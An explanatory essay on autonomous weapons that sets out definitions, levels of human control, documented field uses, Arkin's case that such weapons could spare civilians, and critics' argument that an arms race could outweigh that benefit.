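# Autonomous weapons: do fewer civilian deaths answer the arms-race objection?

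## What autonomous weapons are and what the dispute is about

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further intervention by a human operator. Armed forces already have some, mostly guns and missiles that shoot down incoming rockets, and arms makers are now building drones that can look for vehicles or people in a similar way. Defenders say a machine could strike more selectively than a tired or frightened soldier, and so kill fewer civilians. Many critics doubt that. Many of them also say it wouldn't settle the matter if it were true, because even a weapon that never hit a bystander could set off an arms race, make it easier for governments to use force, and make war between great powers more likely. The question is whether the case against these weapons would fail if they killed fewer civilians.

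In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in American defence and intelligence, President Trump wrote in a single sentence that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" and keep the United States technically ahead of its adversaries. He was writing about military AI in general, but the argument about autonomous weapons also combines the promise of less harm to civilians with a wish to outpace rivals.

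### Two definitions and a missile

Much of the debate starts from the American definition. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs how the US military develops and fields autonomous weapons, defines them as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force on it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive had dropped the word "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator", but the change matters less than it might seem, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person. The definition depends on the human's role in choosing and attacking the target. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, points out that technical sophistication is not the main test, so crude devices can qualify and sophistication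 alone is not enough.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, defines the term in nearly the same way but also describes how the weapon works. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals. When the readings match a "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon strikes. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, which particular target the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where, as the ICRC noted in its position of May 2021.

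The two definitions differ on borderline cases. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the Department of Defense leaves mines out of its directive. The ICRC paper also excludes software that only helps people pick targets, so a good deal of what newspapers call "AI warfare" falls outside the subject.

A stricter definition can exclude every existing weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, quote a 2011 British military document that reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of "understanding higher level intent and direction". No existing weapon comes near that, so British diplomats could tell a UN meeting in 2016 that autonomous weapons "do not, and may never, exist". States still have no binding definition, though a UN expert group settled on a characterisation close to the American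 one in September 2026, and campaigners including Human Rights Watch (2026) want governments to negotiate a treaty based on that group's report. The American directive may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that the White House order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to be reviewed every year. No new version is publicly known.

The British Brimstone missile, which aircraft fire at ground targets, is autonomous in its fire-and-forget mode but not in its laser-guided mode, so it is risky to call a weapon autonomous without saying how its crew is using it. In laser-guided mode, Amoroso and Tamburrini explain, a human operator picks the specific target. In fire-and-forget mode, the crew loads targeting data into the missile, including the limits of a search area, and the missile then looks for armoured vehicles in that area, selects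 one and attacks it without further human involvement. Crews choose between the modes according to the situation, for example whether civilians or friendly troops are nearby.

The Department of Defense classes weapons as *semi-autonomous* if they attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and it includes some fire-and-forget munitions in this category. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but all tanks of a given model are not. If a crew has seen a column of tanks and sets the search area so tightly that the missile's seeker should find only that column, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the crew instead marks out a stretch of country where tanks might turn up, the same missile, in the same mode and with the same software, is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an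 Overhaul* gives a case that the directive leaves open. A commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered. It isn't clear that the commander's original selection still allows the drones to hunt the tanks one by one.

### How much the human does

The operator of a remotely controlled weapon steers it from somewhere else, chooses the target and fires. The only difference from a pilot in a cockpit is that the operator is not on board. Most of what people say about "drones" concerns these weapons.

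Requiring human approval of each strike goes a step further. The machine finds and tracks a possible target but cannot fire until a person says yes. South Korea's Super aEgis II, a fixed robotic gun for the border with the North, has a mode in which it waits for a "go" command. It also has a mode in which it can identify, track and fire on intruders without further human input, so it is another weapon that is autonomous in one mode but not in another.

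Under human supervision, by contrast, the weapon fires unless somebody stops it. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, comes close to this. Operators tell the system in advance which area to protect. It detects a launch, calculates where the rocket is heading, and fires an interceptor only if the rocket threatens that area. An operator can in principle override the shot but has only a fraction of a second to do it, and Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that the system is autonomous in practice.

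Full autonomy means that no human approves the strike or stands by to stop it. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, or drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Since the early 1990s the Harpy has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own, and according to Just Security it arguably met the Pentagon's technical definition from the start.

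People often speak of a human "in the loop" (approving), "on the loop" (supervising) or "out of the loop" (absent). The Department of Defense counts supervised weapons as autonomous because the supervisor may intervene but the weapon can act without intervention. The American directive doesn't require a human in the loop, but it does require that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2016, American diplomats described this phrase as deliberately vague because the right level varies with the setting.

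### What the weapon attacks

The arguments also depend on what a weapon attacks. The civilian question is hardest for weapons that select people, because a person's legal protection can change in seconds, when a fighter surrenders or falls wounded. The ICRC considers general target profiles poorly suited to such changes. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and restrict all others. American policy also treats people as a special case, but less strictly. An older version of the Department of Defense directive let supervised autonomous weapons defend bases and vehicles "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 text keeps a fast track for supervised defences against equipment. An autonomous weapon that would select people needs approval from three senior officials before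 formal development and from three before fielding, two of whom are the same at both stages. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

Crewed vehicles and buildings vary in how easily a machine can identify them as lawful targets. A warship or tank is military by nature, so a machine that recognises its shape has most of what it needs to attack lawfully, although the attack kills people inside. A house that soldiers are firing from is military only because of that use, and recognising the use depends on context, which sensors and target profiles handle badly.

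Some autonomous weapons, such as rocket interceptors and drones that attack other drones, target machines. The argument about civilian deaths barely applies to them, but the argument about peace applies strongly. Amoroso and Tamburrini point to swarms that could mount massive attacks on unoccupied enemy infrastructure. Such weapons might kill no one directly and still threaten the stability of relations between states. A ban on machines that kill people would not cover them, and neither would a defence of autonomous weapons that rested only on sparing civilians.

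### Precise, selective and lawful

Suppose an army's files wrongly list a schoolteacher as an enemy commander, and the army sends a drone to kill him. The drone finds him, hits him, and harms nobody else.

The drone's *precision*, how closely it hits the point at which its users aimed it, was perfect, and so was its *selective targeting*, the ability to hit intended targets and leave other people and objects unharmed. But the strike killed a civilian, a schoolteacher. *Distinction* is the legal duty to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians as such. Whether anyone broke the law depends on what the attackers knew and what they could have checked. Better aim would not have saved the schoolteacher, because the mistake came before the launch.

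If the files are right and the man is a commander sitting in a full café, distinction no longer rules out the attack, but *proportionality* may. It bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A better weapon does help here, because a drone that can kill one man at a table without bringing down the roof reduces the expected civilian harm and may make an otherwise unlawful attack lawful.

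In both versions a human named the target. With an autonomous weapon nobody does, so the legal judgement has to come earlier and cover more. The ICRC argues that before activating the weapon, commanders must make sure that every strike it might carry out would be lawful throughout the area and period in which it is active, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. That is manageable for a gun that protects a warship on the open sea, but harder for a drone over a town, where commanders would need to know a great deal in advance.

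All of this belongs to the law of conduct in war (*jus in bello*), which governs how fighters may use force once a war has begun. A separate body of law, on resort to war (*jus ad bellum*), governs when a state may use force at all. Its central rule is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with exceptions such as self-defence. A state can break either body of law while obeying the other. An aggressor's army, for example, can follow every rule of conduct. Similarly, a weapon might pass every test of distinction and proportionality and still make wars easier to start, and some lawyers object under the Charter on that ground. The arms-race objection fits neither body of law very well. Building weapons faster than a rival is not in itself illegal, so the objection has to rest mainly on what the build-up would lead to.

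A *narrow appraisal* judges a weapon only by its effects on the battlefield. A *wide appraisal* also considers its effects on arms races, the frequency of war and nuclear deterrence. The philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, one of the pair quoted above, is among those who have argued for the wide appraisal.

### What is in the field

The well-documented uses of autonomous weapons are fairly limited. According to an ICRC paper published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026, militaries typically use them only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human supervises almost all of them in real time. Close-in guns on ships and systems that protect armoured vehicles from incoming projectiles are the standard examples. The ICRC warns in the same paper that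 militaries are loosening these limits.

Software that takes over the last part of an attack is also in use. In June 2025, Ukraine sent quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Just Security reports that operators still selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but that each drone could adjust its path after losing the radio link, pick out and rank targets with its camera, and detonate on impact. Under the Pentagon's definitions, these drones are semi-autonomous.

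There is less evidence of weapons that hunt and kill without a human choosing the target. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, but this account comes from Russia's enemy. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's arms industry claimed that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, but neither claim has been proved.

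The longest-running dispute is over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. A 2021 UN Security Council report described its use against supply convoys and retreating fighters in the Libyan civil war, without a data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone was choosing its own targets. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. The missing data link doesn't settle the question, because the wreckage would look the same whether a human picked the target before the connection dropped or the drone picked it afterwards.

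Wreckage can show what a weapon was able to do, but not which setting its crew chose or what orders they had, and those determine whether a strike was autonomous. The people who know also have reasons to distort the truth. A Just Security article notes that contractors tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission with an operator "on the loop", only supervising it, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator still had to approve each attack. The Just Security article reads the Pentagon's directive as authorising no offensive, fully autonomous weapons at present. That reading is generous, because the directive sets out a process for approving such weapons and does not ban them. The article found no reports that the United States had deployed them,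 and no direct statement from the Pentagon ruling out such deployments.

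## The case that autonomous weapons would spare civilians

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, is the best-known defender of the view that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Arkin (2015) wrote that he was against "killing in all its manifold forms" and hoped nobody would ever need autonomous weapons. But he expects wars to continue, thinks soldiers kill far too many civilians, and has more hope of improving robots than of improving people.

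Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gave most of the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Soldiers often harm civilians, sometimes criminally and sometimes by mistake.
2. Much of this harm comes from fear, anger, the urge to protect oneself and the way stress distorts judgement.
3. A machine need have none of these. It can hold fire at the risk of its own destruction, and it can combine data from more sensors, faster, than a person can.
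4. So machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.
5. If they do, armed forces have a duty to use them.

IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* is more cautious about a duty to use autonomous weapons than about its other claims, saying only that there "may even exist a moral imperative" to use them. It compares them with guided bombs, whose use in cities Human Rights Watch had called a moral imperative. The comparison is a little generous to autonomous weapons, because they have to pick the target as well as hit it, whereas a person picks the target for a guided bomb.

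### What soldiers do wrong, and why

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a survey that the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006) carried out among American troops in Iraq. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, and according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers* it was the first survey in its series to cover battlefield ethics. About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging Iraqi property, when it wasn't necessary. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. On several questions the marines gave worse answers than the soldiers:

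| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

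Troops who were very angry, had seen a lot of combat or screened positive for a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. That fits Arkin's view that emotion causes abuse, though a survey taken at one moment can't show how much of the anger came before the mistreatment.

The survey is a poor guide to civilian deaths because its question about mistreatment covered blows and damaged property, and most of its other figures measure opinions. In the US Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official said that the troops who had hostile thoughts had not acted on them. That can't be true of everyone, given the 10% who admitted mistreatment, but she was right that a hostile answer doesn't mean a soldier killed a civilian.

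In a 2018 report for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, Larry Lewis found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. The troops hit the people they were aiming at but were wrong about who those people were. In May 2011, for example, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge, one of whom seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for the previous week. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four others. They were aged 6 to 17 and had been cutting grass for their animals with sickles.

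This is better evidence for Arkin than the survey is. The soldiers in Kunar were in danger, expected an attack and saw what they expected. Arkin calls this "scenario fulfillment" and believes it contributed to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A machine with no life to protect could have waited or gone closer to look.

Other incidents fit his account less well. In February 2010, a Predator drone crew watched a small group of vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours. By the end, the vehicles were 12 km from the American troops they supposedly threatened. The crew, who were in no danger, described the vehicles to the troops in more aggressive terms than the imagery analysts had used. The analysts' report of seeing children never reached the troops, who called in helicopters. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties. A machine that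 combined all the data might have done better, but the analysts also had no direct line to the troops, and having one might have helped too.

Machines, which have no emotions, can make the same kind of mistake. In April 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system in Iraq classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode without checking the available information, and a few seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot.

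Arkin also lists motives for killing civilians that have little to do with stress, including ethnic cleansing, looting, punishing a population and military usefulness. He says that such thinking is alien to AI and likely to remain so. He may be right, but the people who own the weapons might still have these motives. A government that wants to terrorise a town could use weapons that simply follow its orders, whereas soldiers sometimes refuse.

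### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory built a prototype of software designed to keep an autonomous weapon within the law. He called it an *ethical governor*, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The software sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapons themselves, and can allow, change or block the attack.

Suppose the program proposes to bomb a convoy. The sensor software has already labelled the vehicles as enemy, with a degree of certainty. If the certainty is too low for the mission, the governor blocks the attack. Otherwise it turns the situation into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital", and checks these against stored rules. Some rules are prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement (the military's own orders on when to fire).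 Breaking any one of them blocks the attack. Others are obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. At least one obligation must apply, so the governor holds fire even against a lawful target unless the orders call for an attack.

The governor then checks proportionality. It tests different weapons and release points, rejects any that would break a prohibition, and looks for the option that would destroy the target with the least harm to everything else. A table rates the military importance of targets from 1 to 5 and sets how much harm is acceptable at each level, such as low collateral damage at level 2 and high at level 5. If the harm would be too great, the governor tests a less powerful weapon, and if there are none left to test, it blocks the attack.

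In one simulated test, a drone found enemy troops at a funeral. The stored rules protected cemeteries as cultural property, so the governor blocked the attack. In another test, a convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a point where releasing a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings, and it allowed the attack even though the people in the taxi might die.

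These tests show that software can apply rules to facts once it has the facts. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the program's instruction is to hold fire and tell friendly troops to take a prisoner. But the governor relies on the sensor software to determine whether someone has surrendered, and the designers openly assumed that accurate identification would one day be possible. They also made up the weapon data and the table of acceptable harm for the demonstration. There is little sign that the design has reached a real weapon. Arkin told Hyman, a science writer, that "you never really know" what the Pentagon will do with such a project.

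### Arkin's own limits

Arkin would restrict these weapons more tightly than his reputation suggests. In 2015 he wanted them used only for specialised missions in which the moral questions are narrow enough to prepare for, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the edge of a demilitarised zone. He would use them in intense wars between states but not in counterinsurgency, so that they rarely encounter civilians. They would work alongside soldiers, and a human could override them. In a chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he added that the robot, like a soldier, acts only in support of a mission that someone has given it.

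Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, also argued that armed forces should not use autonomous weapons in war until the weapons have demonstrated humanitarian benefits by outperforming soldiers in avoiding noncombatant casualties. He supported a moratorium until then, and a ban if the technology turns out not to reduce collateral damage.

Much of the misconduct Arkin describes comes from Vietnam and the insurgency in Iraq, where fighters mixed with the population, but these limits would keep the robots out of those wars. Lewis noted that American forces found it easier to tell fighters from civilians during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when most Iraqi troops wore uniforms and stayed away from civilian areas, and that civilian casualties became more of a challenge once the insurgencies developed. So the robots would mostly fight where there is less room to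 reduce civilian deaths. Room clearing is also an odd item on Arkin's list, since the rooms may have families in them.

A weapon's benefit to civilians is also hard to prove before anyone uses it. Lewis wants states to compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people, but the most convincing figures would come from combat. Simulations and exercises could rule out bad designs, but they are less good at reproducing an enemy who is trying to fool the sensors.

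Military writers have moved on to how autonomous weapons should be used. A 2026 monograph from the US Army War College Press examines when, where and how to employ them in three missions: attacking critical targets, protecting forces and denying terrain to the enemy. Guarding a perimeter would fit easily into that list.

### The American and philosophical versions

The United States made its official case in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper it submitted to states meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. It names five ways to reduce the risk to civilians. Munitions can destroy or disarm themselves, so that a stray shell or forgotten mine doesn't kill anyone later. AI can search surveillance video and alert commanders to civilians they would have missed. Better modelling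 can predict what a bomb will do to its surroundings. Weapons that identify, track, select and attack targets automatically can hit them more accurately. Robots can reduce the need to shoot back at once, for example by scouting ahead of a patrol or by intercepting incoming rockets while the troops work out who fired them.

Most of these are sensible ideas, but few of the examples are autonomous weapons by the Pentagon's own definition. The paper cites the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, but describes such missiles as finding the target that the operator intends to hit. It also cites a computerised rifle sight that puts a bullet within half an inch at half a mile, but that accuracy doesn't ensure that the shooter has chosen the right person. The examples closest to real autonomy are a bomb whose submunitions search for armoured vehicles and a gun that shoots down rockets and shells, and the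 gun doesn't target people. The paper makes a good case for putting computers in weapons but gives little support for letting weapons choose their targets. The American delegation nonetheless concluded that states should not "stigmatize or ban" the technology, and it repeated the same five ways in the United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020).

Lewis makes a legal version of the argument. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. If autonomous weapons turned out to hit the wrong people less often than other weapons, he argues, using them might count as such a precaution. Arkin's moral duty would then be closer to a legal one.

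In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Erich Riesen builds on a principle that Bradley Strawser used to defend remotely controlled drones: a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends this to psychological and moral risks, such as trauma and guilt, which a drone pilot in Nevada still faces. He concludes that a state ought to use autonomous weapons as soon as they match the average performance of weapons under human control.

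Riesen's argument about civilians depends on a robot having no life to lose. An army can require more certainty before a robot fires, and can send it to disarm people whom soldiers would have shot. Riesen cites the engineer John Canning's "dream machine", which would attack weapons instead of the people holding them, so that a householder with a gun for protection might lose only the gun. But Riesen says this applies equally to remote-controlled robots. On his account, the added benefit of full autonomy goes mainly to soldiers on the side that owns the robots.

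Riesen sets aside arms races, economic cost and relative military power, and says he isn't giving an overall verdict. He claims that anyone who wants a ban must give reasons that outweigh the benefits he describes. That is fair, and a critic who fears a larger war can accept it without giving up the arms-race objection.

### Whether a machine can recognise a lawful target

Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, lists many things a machine would have to get right. It would have to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella at any angle, in bad light and while moving. It would also have to find and count unarmed people, including children, because proportionality depends on them. Even when it identified objects correctly, it would have to judge their context, because in many parts of the world men carry guns without taking part in any war, peacekeepers may be near a legitimate target, and children climb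 on old tanks in playgrounds.

Combatants who have surrendered or are seriously wounded are also off limits, but neither condition is always easy to see. A wounded soldier lying alone in a ditch can look like one lying in ambush. A warship that is barely afloat, with its whole crew at the pumps, may have the same radar profile as one about to fire. Some people have suggested that soldiers carry electronic surrender beacons, but Sparrow points out that a beacon won't help a soldier too badly hurt to signal.

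Proportionality is harder still, because the number of civilian deaths that an attack may risk depends on what the attack would achieve, whether another weapon or another day would work instead, and what the enemy will do next. Sparrow doubts that a computer could judge this without human-level general intelligence. He also thinks the ethical governor wrongly treats ethics as a set of ranked rules, when moral judgement depends on concepts such as intention and justice that no list of rules captures.

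Some of these objections have held up better than others. Computer vision has improved a great deal since Sparrow wrote, so the umbrella is now a weaker example. AI systems can also discuss unfamiliar situations in ways that nobody could have written out as rules, so it is risky to say that no computer could ever handle the context. But a system that usually answers well may still fail when an enemy is trying to deceive it. Some of the relevant facts also can't be seen by even a better camera. Whether a man in ordinary clothes is a fighter, for example, can depend on what he did last week.

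Arkin concedes much of this. He lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" and calls recognising fighters who are out of action a profound challenge, but he denies that there is any fundamental scientific barrier. In 2015 he argued that AI researchers who think machines can never outdo humans in narrow battlefield situations are in effect declaring artificial intelligence unattainable. That conclusion is too hasty, because someone can expect AI to advance greatly and still think that spotting a surrender through smoke will stay unreliable for a long time.

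His better reply is to narrow the task, and here Sparrow largely agrees with him. Few submarines are civilian, and when Sparrow was writing, targeting systems could already tell military aircraft, tanks and artillery from civilian aircraft and vehicles. If an armed force confines its weapons to a defined area with few civilians, and the battle matters enough to justify destroying any military object there, people have made most of the difficult judgements in advance. Sparrow accepts that machines might even prove more reliable than humans in such places, though he thinks the problem of wounded and surrendering combatants remains. He expects the difficulties in cities to last for the foreseeable future. He still supports a ban, because he believes leaving killing to a machine shows disrespect for the victims.

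Arkin has also suggested that a human could monitor the machine's reasoning and step in. Sparrow replies that a weapon that has to contact an operator loses its speed and its ability to work without a radio link, and that a machine too crude to answer an ethical question is also too crude to recognize one. He is right about the radio link, but his second claim goes too far, because a simple rule such as "ask if there is anyone near the target" needs only a detector of people. The more worrying case is a machine that gives a definite but wrong answer, as the Patriot battery did when it classified the jet as a missile.

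### Better than whom?

The case for autonomous weapons depends heavily on what they are compared with. Arkin compares them with soldiers as they actually behave, which he calls a low bar. Riesen uses the average performance of weapons under human control. Sparrow thinks the standard for protecting civilians from deliberate or negligent attack may have to be perfection. He argues that an army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse itself by pointing out that others kill three.

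Sparrow's standard makes sense for murder and carelessness, but less sense for the honest mistakes that Lewis found behind so many casualties. No commander can promise that frightened young soldiers will never mistake a sickle for a rifle, so if a known risk of error were enough to rule out a weapon, it would also rule out the use of infantry. But Sparrow is right that a lower death toll settles the question only for someone who thinks nothing else matters.

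Soldiers' behaviour can also improve. After an attack in Bala Balouk in May 2009 killed at least 26 civilians by American estimates, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations. It studied normal civilian activity before acting and positioned snipers in advance so that troops would rely less on artillery and bombs. Lewis reports that the force then caused fewer civilian casualties, without apparent harm to its missions or its own safety. Training may also help. According to MDedge's *Iraqi Civilians Hit Hard by Suicide Bombs*, Christopher Warner and colleagues found that an army ethics course improved soldiers' behaviour towards noncombatants, by the soldiers' own account. A robot that treats civilians better than the troops of 2006 did might not do better than well-trained troops with improved procedures.

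The fairest comparison is between the autonomous weapon and a human operator with the same sensors, the same time to look and the same safe distance. In an invented example using Sparrow's numbers, soldiers on the ground kill three civilians for every ten combatants, the autonomous weapon kills two, and a remote operator using the same machine kills one. The autonomous weapon would meet Arkin's threshold for use in battle, although it would kill twice as many civilians as the remotely operated machine.

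The ranking could also be reversed, because operators who are out of danger and have good cameras make mistakes too, as the drone crew over Uruzgan did. Lewis cites a study in which drones in Afghanistan caused civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, and he blames the procedures around the drones. Still, a duty to use autonomous weapons follows only if they beat the best available alternative, a comparison supporters sometimes skip. Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres argue that sufficiently advanced autonomous weapons "could become the only ethical means for waging war", but that would require the weapons to outperform people assisted by machines.

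### Whether the benefit needs autonomy

Most of the advantages on Arkin's list don't require a weapon to choose its own targets. Remote control already removes the need for self-protection. Software can combine sensor data and show the result to a person. It can also warn an angry soldier that a school is behind the target. Arkin himself welcomes "ethical advisory systems" for soldiers.

Lewis's evidence supports the same conclusion. He thinks the reforms in Afghanistan worked because they moved decisions to an earlier, calmer stage and left soldiers less to decide under pressure. He recommends using AI throughout the targeting process, including in tools that never fire anything. A press release from CNA (2018) gives the example of a 2017 airstrike on a bridge over the Euphrates. The strike caused no civilian casualties, but it cut off Raqqa's water supply because the bridge carried a main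 pipeline. Better analysis could have identified that risk before anyone chose a weapon. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) developed a research programme on how armed forces could use AI to protect civilians.

One weakness of decision aids is that people trust them too much. Lewis warns that operators may accept a computer's recommendation without question. A person who approves every suggestion within a second adds little protection, and the decision aid then differs little in practice from an autonomous weapon.

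Autonomy has an advantage over human control when no operator can be reached or react fast enough. Enemies can jam radio links and attack satellites, submarines have to stay silent to survive, and some missiles arrive too quickly for anyone to approve the response. The alternative to an autonomous weapon may then be worse than a careful operator, such as an artillery barrage across the whole area. But few civilians are under the sea or in the path of an incoming missile, so autonomy could spare them mainly in towns where radio links are down. Those are also the places where a machine would be least able to distinguish the people it may lawfully attack from those it may not.

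## The case that an arms race would cost more than such weapons save

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), announced by AI researchers, called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signatories granted that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties for the side that owned the machines, and they did not claim that the weapons would hit the wrong people. But they expected a global arms race to be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. Autonomous weapons would then become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap to mass-produce and sooner or later in the hands of terrorists, dictators and warlords.

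Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped launch the letter, wrote in "Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons" (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed it. The signatures are good evidence of what AI researchers think of such weapons, but knowing how to build AI doesn't make them experts on what causes wars.

Russell came to think that campaigners had made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidental attacks on civilians, and that both sides of the debate paid too much attention to accuracy. He says people who argue that accurate weapons protect civilians assume that armies will use them much as they use remotely controlled drones. If more parties use them, more often and in more confusing settings, civilian deaths could rise even though each strike is more accurate. Toby Walsh, who also helped publish the letter, complained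 in The Conversation that a philosopher who attacked it had never addressed its main argument, that an arms race would end in disaster. He added that the signatories did not object to defensive weapons such as the Phalanx, a gun that protects ships.

The letter is too short to explain how the disaster would come about, but later writers have described the steps. They argue that software spreads easily, so rivals fear falling behind and test too little. Governments with fewer soldiers at risk find force easier to use. Opposing machines then react to each other faster than people can intervene, and some of these machines threaten nuclear forces.

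### Granting the civilian benefit

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) make the version of the argument that concedes most to defenders of the weapons. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, they assume that autonomous weapons will comply with basic military ethics and will not increase civilian casualties. They think this is optimistic, but assume it because it makes their own case harder to prove. They still conclude that wars would become more frequent, and that this would harm global stability even if the weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Better engineering wouldn't help, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers.

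If autonomous weapons halved the civilian deaths in an average war, the number of such wars would have to more than double before civilians were worse off. More frequent wars could therefore cancel the benefit, but whether they would depends on how many extra wars there are and how big they get.

A count of battlefield deaths could also easily miss some of the harms that Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe. A weak country that can't kill an invader's soldiers may turn to terrorism or assassination, which could kill civilians in the invader's own cities. Having fewer people on the battlefield also means fewer witnesses, which makes war crimes easier to hide.

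The main remedy Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose is to keep soldiers fighting alongside the machines. This is uncomfortable, because it is partly meant to leave people in danger so that governments will hesitate to go to war. It also conflicts with Riesen's principle that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk. They could answer that the risk is necessary if it prevents wars, but then they need good evidence that it does.

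### Cheap software and worried rivals

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that autonomous weapons are easier to acquire than nuclear ones. Autonomy mostly takes software, which people can copy or steal, and parts from the civilian market, whereas a nuclear bomb takes ores, centrifuges and a huge state effort. The price of the laser sensors that self-driving cars use, for example, had recently fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The number of countries with armed drones rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016, and Altmann and Sauer think any country that can develop such drones could make some of them autonomous.

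The computers aren't a serious obstacle either. Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked up the specifications of the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its onboard computer could perform 100 trillion operations a second, about a forty-eighth of the threshold for American export controls on chips at the time.

Copying software would lead to widespread arsenals only if the copies produced weapons that work, which is only partly true. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect a shortage of good military data to limit both the weapons' effectiveness and their spread, and Altmann and Sauer accept that sensors and explosives largely determine what a weapon can do. A crude weapon is therefore easier to copy than a selective one, since someone could take the part of the program that finds people and leave out the part that holds fire. The weapons might then spread widely while the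 civilian benefit Arkin hopes for stayed with a few careful armies, and civilians could be worse off even without a war between great powers.

In an *arms race*, each state builds up its weapons largely because its rival does. In 2016 Bob Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events moved faster than human reactions. But he added that the country might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete. Both sides might prefer that neither delegates, but what each fears most is being the only one that doesn't.

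Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute calls arms races "very easy to lose, but very difficult to win". In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), he explains that a state can lose by failing to compete or by competing so hard that everyone ends up in more danger. A reader commented that both sides can know this and still fail to cooperate, and Aguirre agreed.

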